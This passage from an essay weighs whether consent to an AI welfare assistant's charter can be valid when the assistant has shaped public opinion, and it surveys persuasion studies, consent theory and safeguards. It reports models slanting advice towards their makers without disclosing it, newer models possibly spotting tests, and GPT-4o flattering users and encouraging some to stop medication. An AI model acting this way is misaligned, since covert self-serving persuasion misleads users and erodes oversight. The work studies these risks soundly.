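*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) used questions whose answers should not depend on which company is involved. In one, a user says she is thinking of investing in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

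Another of their tests is closer to the slanted briefing in the case of the 101. A user is deciding whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one, and asks for research on how important it is for work to be interesting. The Claude models described the research as more favourable to leaving when the new job was at Anthropic than when the user already worked there. Part of the difference came from the choice of papers. Claude Fable 5, for instance, was much more likely to mention a paper on how people can make a dull job more interesting when this helped Anthropic. Each paper may be real and each summary reasonable, so the user would have to compare answers to different versions of her question to notice the slant.

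The models often did not disclose the bias. When asked about the AI bubble, the Claude models frequently mentioned a conflict of interest in their reasoning, but they rarely said that it had affected their answer. Betley and colleagues caution that many of the biases they found were small. They also developed most of their tests on Claude models, which probably makes those models look worse relative to others.

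OpenAI's models were partial in the first study and neutral on the AI bubble in the second, so a result on one kind of question does not reliably predict the result on another. Neither study included questions about a charter. But the results for Google's models suggest that a capable AI system need not favour its maker, and in Finke and Casper's study the newest models from the four companies whose models were partial were the least partial. This could mean that developers are fixing the problem, or that newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested.

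Finke and Casper do not know what caused the partiality. A company may have intended it or produced it by accident, for example by training a model on text its employees wrote. They also consider the possibility that a model worked out for itself that protecting its maker's reputation is useful.

### From an experiment to the assembly of 101

None of these studies shows a deployed AI system lastingly shifting public opinion towards rules that favour that system. The persuasion experiments measured the effect of arguments that researchers had told the models to make. The two studies of favouritism measured what models wrote, not whether anyone believed it. In *DeliberationBench*, people changed their minds about rules for chatbots but showed no sign of moving towards the interests of the company whose model they were talking to.

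We can still estimate how an effect of a realistic size would change the vote. Most of the results above are hard to use for this because they measure points on an agreement scale, not votes. A 10-point shift turns an opponent of the charter into a supporter if they start at 45 out of 100, but not if they start at 20. Chen and colleagues also counted supporters, and found that the chatbot in their first experiment increased the share of people who supported the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points.

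Suppose the assistant raises public support for the charter from 40% to 52%, and a fair lottery then chooses the 101 members. Suppose also that 40% of the effect remains after a month and 14% after ten months, roughly as in the follow-ups by Hackenburg and colleagues. The next table shows the chance of a majority for the charter if the lottery and the vote take place immediately, after a month or after ten months.

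| Time since the influence | Public support | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | 40% | 2% |
| None | 52% | 66% |
| One month | 45% | 15% |
| Ten months | 42% | 5% |

The effect also depends on how many people the assistant reaches. If only half the public had such a conversation, support would rise to 46% and the chance of a majority immediately afterwards would be about 21%. People may also be harder to persuade about a charter than about tuition policy, because they have firmer opinions about who decides their welfare claims, or easier to persuade, because they know so little about the charter.

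Influencing assembly members directly could be more effective than influencing the public. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with an AI in everyday life. But assembly members have agreed to spend several weekends on one question, and they vote soon afterwards. If they used the assistant to understand the charter, they would be in much the same position as the participants in the experiments.

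A fair lottery would give the charter about 40 supporters and 61 opponents on the first day. The charter would pass if 11 of the opponents (18%) changed sides and no supporters did. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders. Some of those who switched would have changed their answer anyway, and no participants had fellow members to argue with before a vote.

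## Can the arrangement be legitimate if the consent fails?

A charter may have authority even if the vote for it fails as consent, provided authority can come from somewhere else. Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, points out that void consent shows only that no authority comes from that consent. Anyone who concludes that there is no authority at all is assuming that authority always requires consent, which would also put the authority of most governments in doubt.

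### Hume and the missing contract

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that nearly every government on record began with conquest or usurpation. Even in England's Revolution of 1688, which contract theorists admired, he noted that "the majority of seven hundred" decided for nearly ten million people. He also denied that people consent to a government by staying in the country. A poor artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day cannot realistically leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can escape the captain's rule only by jumping into the sea.

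Hume called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government, but thought it too rare to be the only one. He argued that people have a duty to obey because society could not survive without magistrates, and magistrates are useless if nobody obeys them. A promise to obey adds nothing to this explanation, since the duty to keep promises also exists because society needs it.

Simmons (1999) defends the opposite conclusion in *Justification and Legitimacy*. If hardly anyone has consented, most governments may lack the authority they claim. He distinguishes a state's justification from its legitimacy. A state is justified if it is morally acceptable and better than any realistic life without a state. It is legitimate towards a particular person if it has the right to impose duties on her and make her comply, which requires her consent. An insurance company may be efficient, charitable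 and cheap, but that doesn't entitle it to enrol people without their agreement and send them bills. His conclusion is less drastic than it sounds, because people without political obligations still have a duty not to harm others and usually have good reason not to undermine a decent state.

Hume's argument supports governments better than it supports the charter. A country needs somebody to settle welfare claims, but human officials already do this in the case of the 101. Hume thought the obligation to have some government was very strong, while the claim of any particular one was often "more uncertain and dubious". On Simmons's view, the charter could bind only the people who validly consented to it. A welfare office could work like this by letting each claimant choose between the assistant and an official, though taxpayers would have no choice about paying for the mistakes.

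### What reasonable people would accept

Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under suitable conditions, whether or not they ever give it. Doctors rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious patient. The philosopher Enoch discusses several cases that seem to call for the idea, but finds it puzzling that an agreement nobody made could change what anyone is allowed to do.

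In the patient's case, the standard is what she herself would have said, given her own beliefs and wishes. Applied to the public, this standard counts against the charter, because only 40% would have said yes without the assistant's influence. Political philosophers usually ask instead what any reasonable person would accept. As Stone and Mittelstadt explain, Rawls held that power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. On that view, the charter would need to be free of reasonable objections, however people voted.

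Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that this standard can settle the details of automated decisions. Rawls designed it for fundamental questions such as basic rights. Software that predicts reoffending raises the narrower question of how to balance jailing people who would not have reoffended against releasing people who do. Welfare decisions involve a similar choice. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to prefer a setting of the assistant that wrongly refuses 3,000 eligible claimants and wrongly pays 1,000 ineligible ones, or a setting that wrongly refuses 1,000 and wrongly pays 3,000.

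The standard is more useful for ruling charters out. A claimant could reasonably reject a charter that let the assistant stop her income with no right of appeal. But someone has to decide which objections are reasonable, and a developer can claim to speak for reasonable people as easily as a court can.

### When refusing would be wrong

Estlund points out that in consent theory, consent is void if it fails certain standards, but a refusal always counts, no matter how bad the reasons for it. He thinks some refusals should be void too. In his example, a flight attendant helping the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. It would be wrong of Joe to refuse. If his refusal released him from her authority, he would escape a duty by behaving despicably.

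Her authority also covers some of her mistakes. If she sends Joe for bandages when it would be wiser to look for water first, he should normally still fetch them. Estlund calls the basis of this authority normative consent. A person is under an authority if it would be wrong to refuse it, even if they do refuse or are never asked.

Estlund accepts that a wrongful refusal often still counts. If a man has borrowed his friend's car several times, it may be wrong of him to refuse to lend his own, but the friend may not simply take it. Refusals of sex always count, even when they break a promise. Estlund admits he has no general test for telling these cases from Joe's. He suggests it may matter that voiding a refusal of authority only puts someone under a duty to obey, while voiding the other refusals would let people interfere with someone's property or body.

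Normative consent can support the charter only if voting against it would be wrong. It could be wrong if 80,000 families were going hungry while they waited for payments and only the assistant could clear the backlog. A comfortable voter who refused out of spite would then resemble Joe. But if the country could hire more officials, or adopt a charter with a right of appeal, a voter could reject this one without wronging anybody. Even if a refusal were void, claimants would have only a duty to comply. By Estlund's own account, that would not by itself permit anyone to do anything, such as stop a family's payments.

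Edmundson (2011) argues that normative consent has too few of the virtues of real consent to establish political obligation. For example, it does not give people the power to say no. Whoever decides which refusals are wrong can overrule any vote or choose not to hold one.

### Better decisions

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another person's. His answer is the service conception, on which authorities serve people by helping them act on reasons they already have. Roughly, an authority is legitimate over someone if she would follow those reasons better by obeying it than by relying on her own judgement. Raz makes an exception for matters that are more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly.

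This suits the officials in the welfare office better than the claimants. An official has reason to pay everyone who is eligible and no one else. If she gets 12% of cases wrong and the assistant gets 5% wrong, she would do better to follow it. A claimant, however, isn't deciding whether to refuse herself the money. She may have good reason to accept the decisions of a fair system, but that reason depends largely on the system's fairness. A mother choosing a school may also think that the choice is hers to make, even if the assistant would choose better.

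Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, rejects Raz's central claim both as a reason for individuals to accept an authority and as a test of whether a state is legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt argue similarly that someone who would manage a friend's money much better than the friend does still has no right to take over. Raz could reply that people's own money falls under his exception, but that doesn't help the charter much, since welfare and schooling are at least as personal as investments.

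Raz also requires that people be able to know when an authority meets his conditions. Placani (2021) doubts that this is feasible, but for the charter it partly is. Independent officials could decide a sample of claims without seeing the assistant's answers and compare the results. This would work well for sums and dates but less well for questions such as whether a claimant is fit to work, because officials who have taken the assistant's advice for years may have adopted its standard of fitness.

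### An equal say

Viehoff notes in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that many people prefer democracy because it gives citizens an equal say, not because it makes the best decisions. Some think this equality is also why citizens have a duty to obey democratic laws. In the version associated with the philosopher Thomas Christiano, someone who defies a democratic decision treats his own judgement as worth more than his fellow citizens'. This explains how 51 people can bind 50 opponents who did not consent.

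Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about this approach for automated systems. They argue that the trouble with power is that it lets some people decide for others, not that it limits freedom, since living together always does that. Equal influence over the decision would remove that complaint, though it wouldn't guarantee a fair or sensible charter.

On this view, every citizen would need an equal say in adopting the charter, and presumably in keeping it. The tilted shortlist clearly fails this standard, because opponents had half the chance of a seat that supporters had. The slanted briefing also fails if it let the developer control which options the members could consider. The year of persuasion is harder to judge, because everyone had the same chance of a seat and every member had one vote. The charter passes if equality means equal votes, but fails if it means equal influence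 over what other people think. Most elections in countries with newspapers would also fail that second test, because the people who run newspapers have more influence over opinion than other citizens do.

An elected parliament could avoid the problems of a bad assembly by adopting the charter as an ordinary law. The voters who elected it would have used the same assistant, but they could at least vote the members out. It is also relatively easy to check whether people had equal votes or an equal chance of being selected for an assembly, because an auditor can do this without deciding whether the charter is a good idea.

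### Can people the system has influenced judge these things?

Each of these alternatives to consent has an advantage over an approval rating, because people can't make its conditions hold just by believing that they do. If the assistant makes more mistakes than the officials, persuading people otherwise won't give it the authority Raz describes. A panel of foreign experts cannot consent to the charter on the country's behalf, but on Raz's view it could discover that the charter had authority anyway.

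The original problem returns when somebody has to decide whether the conditions hold. A public that has learned about welfare from the assistant might sincerely think that nobody reasonable would want a right of appeal, or that voting no would be cruel to the families in the queue. This is a particular problem for Hume, who thought there was "really no other standard" than general opinion for deciding moral controversies. If he is right, an assistant that changed general opinion could change how it is judged.

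Outsiders can check error rates and lottery odds more easily than they can judge what is reasonable. They may have escaped this assistant's influence, but they may use another system with the same slant, or know too little about the country to see why claimants care about appeals. The more a case for the charter depends on moral judgements that the assistant may have influenced, the less anyone should rely on that case when the vote is in doubt.

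### What happens after a void vote

A vote is void if it fails to give or withhold the authority it was supposed to settle. Cancelling such a vote can undo a change, but it cannot bring one about, so it protects people from some kinds of influence and not others:

| Engineered result | If the result stands | If officials treat the vote as void |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to wider powers | The assistant gains powers | It keeps only its old powers |
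| No to wider powers | It keeps its old powers | It keeps its old powers |
| Yes to a restriction | It loses powers | It keeps its old powers |
| No to a restriction | It keeps its old powers | It keeps its old powers |

In the case of the 101, cancelling the vote is a good remedy. The assistant goes back to advising, the officials go on deciding, and nobody has gained authority over anyone. But suppose the assistant already makes binding decisions, and a slanted briefing leads the assembly to reject a charter that would take this power away. Even if everybody later agrees that the vote was a sham, the assistant keeps its power. Estlund's theory can treat a void refusal as equivalent to consent, but only where the refusal was wrong, and members who trusted a misleading briefing did nothing wrong.

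A restriction may not need a vote, so it could be legitimate even if consent to it was engineered. If a rival developer rigged the assembly to stop the assistant from giving dangerous medical advice, the rigging would be a scandal, but the assistant's developer would still have a duty not to endanger people. If the rigged vote instead banned a harmless use, the developer and its willing users would have lost a freedom for no good reason, and cancelling the vote would restore it.

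The remedy is weakest when a system came into use before anyone other than its developer wrote rules for it. If the vote is void, the system is left with the developer's rules or none, and in both cases the developer decides in practice what it does. Nobody approved this distribution of power either. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that power needs legitimating whenever an automated system changes who holds it or what they can do with it. By that standard, developers cannot claim authority just because their rules predate the vote.

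Hume thought that holding power gives a ruler some claim to it, because changes of government cause such disorder. He also observed that people eventually come to see a family of usurpers as their lawful princes. A developer could exploit this by letting one vote after another fail while the arrangement stays in place.

Suppose a developer values its own rules at 10 a year and a restrictive charter at 6. If its rules stay in force until there is a valid vote, it gains 4 for every year without one, so it has a reason to spoil votes if it can do so for less than 4 a year. If a void vote brought in strict temporary limits that the developer valued at only 3, it would be 3 a year worse off spoiling the vote than accepting the charter. But a rival that wanted the developer under strict limits would then have a reason to spoil the vote. No default is neutral, because the choice of default affects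 who will want the vote to fail.

### Justified for the time being

Someone still has to pay benefits and control the system between a void vote and a valid one. Under Simmons's distinction, an arrangement can be justified for now even though nobody has authorised it. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of the laws against murder in apartheid South Africa. The regime was illegitimate, and enforcing those laws did not change that, but preventing murder was reason enough to let it enforce them.

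The example is easier than most because anyone may stop a murderer, with or without a mandate. Running a welfare system is different because it involves giving people orders. If people are naturally free from one another's authority, it is hard to see how good intentions alone could entitle an unauthorised body to do that. A provisional arrangement is therefore safest where it does things that need no new authority.

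Some of what the assistant does could be legitimate even if the consent fails. Suppose that 50,000 of the 80,000 waiting claims are clearly valid. The assistant could approve those, because paying a family doesn't subject it to anyone's authority, and the officials are already entitled to spend the money. Refusing a claim or demanding repayment does involve authority over the claimant, so the officials should decide the other 30,000. Similar reasoning would support temporary limits on a system that was endangering people, even if the vote on those limits was void.

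The arrangement also has to stay reversible, which may be the hardest condition to meet. If the welfare office lets its staff go while the assistant handles the claims, there may be nobody to take over again in three years. Hume's argument from necessity, which was weak when human officials could do the job, would then be strong, but only because the provisional arrangement had left the country unable to manage without the assistant.

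## What safeguards could make the assembly's consent count?

In English law, a court can set aside an agreement for undue influence when one party relied on the other's advice and the adviser stood to gain, even if nobody made a threat. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, said in 1807 that the court looks into "how the intention was produced". A critic of the assembly of 101 similarly wants to know how its members came to vote as they did.

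### How courts treat undue influence

The leading modern authority is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on eight cases. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his business, and later said that he had used undue influence to make her sign.

Anyone who alleges undue influence normally has to prove it. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, explained that two facts together are usually enough unless the other person produces evidence to the contrary. The first is that the person alleging undue influence trusted the other with her financial affairs. The second is that the transaction calls for explanation, because ordinary motives such as friendship or family loyalty don't readily account for it. The court may then infer that the other person abused her trust.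 Lawyers call this the presumption of undue influence.

Trust alone doesn't make a transaction suspect, or every birthday present from a child to a parent would be. Lord Nicholls thought that even a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts did not ordinarily call for explanation, since she often has good reason to support the business that provides the family's income. A deal needs a stronger explanation the worse it is for the weaker party.

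Independent advice can rebut the presumption of undue influence. The House of Lords said that a solicitor should, at a minimum, meet the wife without her husband, explain in plain language how she could lose her home, tell her that the decision is hers alone, and check whether she wants to go ahead or would rather negotiate. He doesn't have to approve of the deal, because adults may make unwise bargains. Even after this advice, someone can understand exactly what she is signing and still be under another person's influence, so the court has to judge whether the advice had an "emancipating effect".

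The bank is a third party in these cases and cannot find out what a couple said to each other at home. The judges did not require it to try, but it has to take precautions whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts, mainly by getting written confirmation from a solicitor that he has advised her. A bank that neglects this can lose its security, even though the husband influenced her and the bank did not.

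### What carries over to a public vote

A government that relies on the assembly's vote is in much the same position as the bank, with the developer in the husband's place. It could never trace what the assistant told each member over several years, but it can recognise when to be careful. Most adults rely on the assistant, and a charter that lets it refuse people welfare without a right of appeal calls for explanation, though one that restricts it does not. In the first case, the developer should have to produce evidence that the members decided for themselves. This leaves open how much influence is too much, as Williams and Rossi also did.

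The comparison fails in other respects. A wife who feels wronged can go to court, but members won over by the assistant are content with the result. The people who complain will be the charter's opponents, whom nobody improperly influenced. A public body would therefore have to examine the vote without waiting for a victim to come forward. A wife can also find a solicitor outside her marriage, but a country where everyone uses the assistant may have no adviser outside its influence.

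Independent advice has disappointed even in private law. Counsel for the wives called it a fiction and a charade, and the Law Society's *Undue influence* reports that many negligence claims arose because solicitors treated their role as little more than a formality. Mishcon de Reya's *Undue influence and joint borrowers* (2025) notes that banks and solicitors have worked with the rules for almost 25 years. The rules are therefore practicable, but that doesn't show how often they stop a determined husband. Lord Nicholls accepted that only a ban on such guarantees could remove the risk completely.

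### An independent convener and separate briefings

The obvious protection against influence over who is selected is an independent convener who runs an auditable lottery. Ovadya and colleagues compare specialist assembly organisers to vendors of election systems. Auditors would need to check the invitations, the quotas and the replacements for members who drop out, because a fair selection algorithm cannot correct a biased pool.

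A convener is independent only if the developer can't get rid of it. Cohen and Suzor describe how Google dismantled an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members, and how most of another company's board resigned when the company failed to consult it about drones armed with tasers. They suggest protecting such positions by law and not letting executives make the appointments. They also point to rules that restrict accounting firms from selling other services to the clients they audit. By the same reasoning, a convener should not be seeking more work from the developer.

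Keeping the assistant out of the briefings, facilitation and summaries addresses process influence. The people who replace the assistant can use the solicitor's minimum duties as a checklist. They should explain what the charter changes and the worst that could happen, tell members plainly that they may vote no, and ask whether they would prefer different terms. In the earlier example, that last question would have brought up the version with a right of appeal, which most members preferred.

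The replacement briefing can fail for lack of facts, because the developer knows the most about the system's errors. In the guarantee cases, the bank must send the solicitor the financial details, and if it refuses, he should withhold his confirmation. A convener could likewise refuse to hold the vote until the developer hands over its test results. It is harder to stop members from asking the assistant about the charter at home. The convener could tell them not to, as judges tell jurors not to research a case, but nobody could easily check.

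### Several rival systems

If people use several assistants instead of one, a slant in one of them reaches fewer voters and a competitor can contradict it. This addresses preference influence only to the extent that the systems lean in different directions, and they may not. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a research agenda on using several chatbots in place of one, reports that most larger models lean slightly to the left on average.

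Suppose everyone uses the same assistant, and it raises each member's chance of voting yes from 40% to 52%. The chance of a majority is then about 66%. Now suppose people use different assistants. Half of the 12-point push is common to all of them, and the other half favours the charter in some and opposes it in others, at random. Average support is then 46%, and the chance of a majority falls to about 21%. That is a large improvement, although the chance would be only 2% without any influence from assistants. People would also have to be able to switch assistants. Ovadya and colleagues observe that AI systems often don't work together, which makes switching difficult, especially when companies build them into devices and services.

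### Warning people before they talk to it

A developer could disclose its interest in the charter, or an independent body could warn people that the assistant may be trying to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments that tested such warnings on 3,208 Americans. The paper was published in September and has not yet been peer reviewed. The AI models argued against most participants' initial opinions, on housing in the first experiment and on one of fifteen political questions in the second.

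The general warning told people that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model was told to argue for. The table shows how much each warning reduced the change in people's answers, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Experiment | Warning | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
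|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, 1,992 people | General | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| Fifteen questions, 1,216 people | General | 3.2 | −0.04 to 6.5 |
| Fifteen questions, 1,216 people | General, plus the model's motive | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |

When Orchinik and Rand combined the results, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). Disclosing the model's motive made no significant difference beyond the general warning. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI in general. They may have reduced persuasion by more than 48%. Because the models mostly argued against people's first answers, some of the change was probably ordinary drift back towards the middle of the scale, which no warning would prevent.

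Telling people only that they are talking to an AI doesn't help. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a persuasive chatbot. It moved their views by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, even without the label. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, which on this evidence would do little to protect voters.

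Warnings have been less effective in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book after secretly designating a fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22% chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61% did. An advance warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered this only to 56%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants in the political experiments could rely on opinions they already had, whereas most shoppers presumably had no view about unfamiliar books. Assembly members may also have no prior view on some clauses of a charter, so warnings may help less with those.

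If a warning halved the assistant's effect on the vote, support would be 46% instead of 52%, and the chance of a majority would again fall from about 66% to 21%. This is optimistic, because the experiments warned people just before a single conversation, while the assembly's members have talked with the assistant for years. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that people may get used to a disclosure and that a company may not disclose honestly, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. If the slant is accidental, there is no instruction to disclose. Members made suspicious by a warning may also dismiss the assistant's true claims along with its misleading ones.

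### Comparing the vote with a parallel assembly

A second assembly could consider the same charter, with members and briefings chosen by people with no connection to the developer. If the two assemblies voted very differently, that would suggest something had influenced the first. But two fair assemblies would seldom vote identically, so the gap would count as evidence only if it were larger than chance would be likely to produce.

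Suppose fair lotteries fill two assemblies of 101 from the same public, and the members vote independently. If p is the share of all 202 members who vote yes, the standard deviation of the gap between the two yes counts is

√(2 × 101 × p × (1 − p)),

or about 7.1 votes when p is close to a half. The table gives the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction. The last column allows for discussion, which tends to make members of the same assembly vote alike. A correlation of only 0.01 between any two members' votes doubles the variance.

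| Yes votes, original assembly | Yes votes, parallel assembly | Gap | Chance, independent votes | Chance, slightly correlated votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 48 | 5 | 53% | 65% |
| 56 | 46 | 10 | 18% | 34% |
| 56 | 41 | 15 | 4% | 15% |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.6% | 5% |

Opposite verdicts are therefore weak evidence of influence on their own. In the first row, the original assembly passes the charter and the parallel one rejects it, yet chance would produce a gap of that size more than half the time. At the usual 5% significance level, a gap of 15 votes indicates influence if the votes are independent, but the gap must reach 21 if they are slightly correlated. An investigator could estimate the correlation by running several parallel assemblies and measuring how much their results differ.

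The test can also often miss real influence, so a small gap does not show that the assistant had no effect. Suppose slanted briefings raise support in the original assembly from 40% to 52%, while support in the parallel one stays at 40%. The expected gap is about 12 votes, and even if members vote independently, it would reach 15 only about 37% of the time. Each assembly would need about 270 members to detect this influence four times out of five.

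Surveying the members on the day they arrive can reveal a tilted selection and also help locate the influence. If both assemblies start near 40, and one finishes at 60 and the other at 40, the cause is probably something that happened inside an assembly. It could be a slant in either set of briefings, so someone still has to read both. A large gap is best treated like a transaction that calls for explanation, which the developer should have to provide.

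A government could also require both assemblies to approve the charter. If a twofold tilt in the selection gives the first assembly a 93% chance of approving it, and a fair parallel assembly has a 2% chance, both will approve it only about 2% of the time. But some popular charters would also fail. One with 55% support would pass a single fair assembly 84% of the time but two fair assemblies only 71% of the time.

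Neither version detects preference influence. If a year of persuasion has raised public support to 52%, both assemblies come from that public and will tend to agree, and both will approve the charter about 44% of the time.

### A higher threshold

Requiring a two-thirds majority, or 68 of the 101 votes, makes every kind of influence harder, because it has to change or replace more members.

| Situation | Chance of 51 votes | Chance of 68 votes |
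|---|---|---|
| 40% support, twofold tilt in selection | 93% | 2% |
| 40% support, threefold tilt in selection | Over 99.9% | 49% |
| Persuasion raises support to 52% | 66% | 0.1% |
| 60% support without any influence | 98% | 8% |
| 70% support without any influence | Over 99.9% | 76% |

The threshold stops moderate influence, but it also blocks a charter that 60% of people support for their own reasons. It doesn't protect against an assistant that can persuade 80% of the public. It also favours the developer when the charter would restrict the system, because the assistant then needs only 34 members to block the charter. A government should therefore require a higher majority only for clauses that grant power, and it would need someone other than the developer to identify those clauses.

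### Expiry and fresh ratification

A charter that lapses unless people renew it reduces the damage from an influenced vote, and a second vote may show what people think once the effect of a campaign has faded. This won't help if daily use of the assistant sustains the effect or if, as in the earlier example of campaign costs, the developer aims for more lasting influence.

The charter could also expire after a specified event instead of on a fixed date. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a public decision could bind a company for two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark. They also describe companies committing in advance to a new process that starts automatically when a given condition is met. A major update to the assistant would be a sensible condition, because the members approved powers for the system as it was before the update. Without an automatic trigger, the developer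 could hold the vote when public opinion suits it.

Expiry works only if somebody can still do the assistant's job, so the charter should specify who takes over if it lapses, and the government should pay to keep those people available.

### Rights to contest and revoke

People can correct some mistakes before the next vote if they have a standing right to challenge the arrangement. Cohen and Suzor argue that this requires the ability to organise, a division of power among several bodies, and information that doesn't come from the company. Existing complaints procedures mostly handle one person at a time, so they do little to help people with the same complaint find one another.

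Australia's robodebt scheme, an unlawful automated system for claiing back welfare payments, shows how many channels people may need. Cohen and Suzor list complaints to the department, a social media campaign, a whistleblower who brought in the press, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation and several Senate inquiries before a Royal Commission exposed the scheme's errors and illegality. If the same assistant had handled the complaints and summarised them for the ombudsman, some of those channels might have been of little use.

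*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent channel through which people report bad experiences with a particular AI system. An administrator looks for patterns across the reports and acts on what it finds. The paper's example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model flattered users and, in some cases, encouraged them to stop taking medication. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But that problem was widespread and easy to joke about, and a slant in what an assistant tells disabled claimants about their chances of appeal would be much less likely to go viral.

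The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider. For a governed system, it should be an outsider, because the reports may be the best evidence for taking power away from the developer. But organised groups can flood a reporting system, so the administrator would need to investigate patterns rather than just count complaints.

A right to revoke the charter goes further. The government could require a new vote if enough citizens signed a petition, and let a simple majority withdraw powers that took two-thirds to grant. This protects people who regret their decision, but the absence of a petition does not show that citizens consent. The board members in Simmons's example stayed silent after the chairman asked for objections, whereas people who trust the assistant's account of its own performance may never think to object.

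### When nearly everyone has used the system

The parallel assembly needs members and organisers whom the assistant has not influenced, but after ten years in which almost every adult has used it, there may be none. The convener, the experts and the auditors will have used it. The few people who have never used it are probably older, poorer or more hostile to technology than the rest, so a difference between them and everyone else may have nothing to do with the assistant.

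The judges in the guarantee cases dealt with a mild version of this problem. They allowed the wife's solicitor to act for her husband as well, although Lord Nicholls recognised that such a solicitor might put her interests second, "perhaps unconsciously". He relied on the solicitor's professional duty to her and thought a separate adviser would cost too much. Such a duty helps against a bias the adviser might notice. But if ten years with the assistant have convinced a convener that appeals are a waste of money, she will leave them off the agenda and believe she has done her duty.

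Records of public opinion from before the assistant arrived are a partial substitute. They are poor evidence of whether people accept the charter, because the people who answered had never seen it, and any rise in support since then may be due to longer queues at the welfare office rather than the assistant's influence. They are more useful for spotting what the assembly's agenda leaves out. Suppose 85% of people once thought that anybody refused a benefit should be able to argue their case to a human. If none of the 101 members now raises the point, the convener has a reason to do so. Governments would have to collect these records before the assistant arrives.

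Comparison with another country can help to separate the assistant's effect from other changes. Suppose support for automated welfare decisions rose from 30% to 52% in a country with the assistant, and from 30% to 40% in a similar country without it. The difference between the two increases is

(52 − 30) − (40 − 30) = 12 points.

With a random sample of 1,000 people in each of the four surveys, the margin of error is about six points either way. The calculation also assumes that support would otherwise have risen equally in both countries, which nobody can verify. People in the second country may use another assistant with the same slant, in which case the comparison would miss any effect the two assistants share. Even if the 12-point effect is real, good information could have caused it.

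The government could avoid some of these problems by running an experiment. It could pay a random sample of adults to stop using the assistant for six months, then compare their views on the charter with everyone else's. A difference would be good evidence of influence, because chance would have decided who stopped. But the experiment would measure only the influence that wears off within six months. If the two groups' views did not differ, the assistant might have had no effect or a lasting one.

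Granting the assistant powers in small, reversible steps depends less on finding people it has not influenced. It might first approve straightforward claims, and later refuse small ones subject to appeal. Independent officials could recheck a sample of its decisions before each extension of its powers, and each new power would lapse unless people renewed it. A mistaken vote would then give it only a little authority for a limited time.

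A country could approve each step and still end up with an arrangement it would have rejected at the start, as Albert and Hahnel's walker illustrates. Every few years, an assembly should therefore compare the whole arrangement with the one before the first step, as well as voting on the latest extension. The comparison will get harder over time, because members who have never dealt with a human welfare officer will have to rely on someone else's description.
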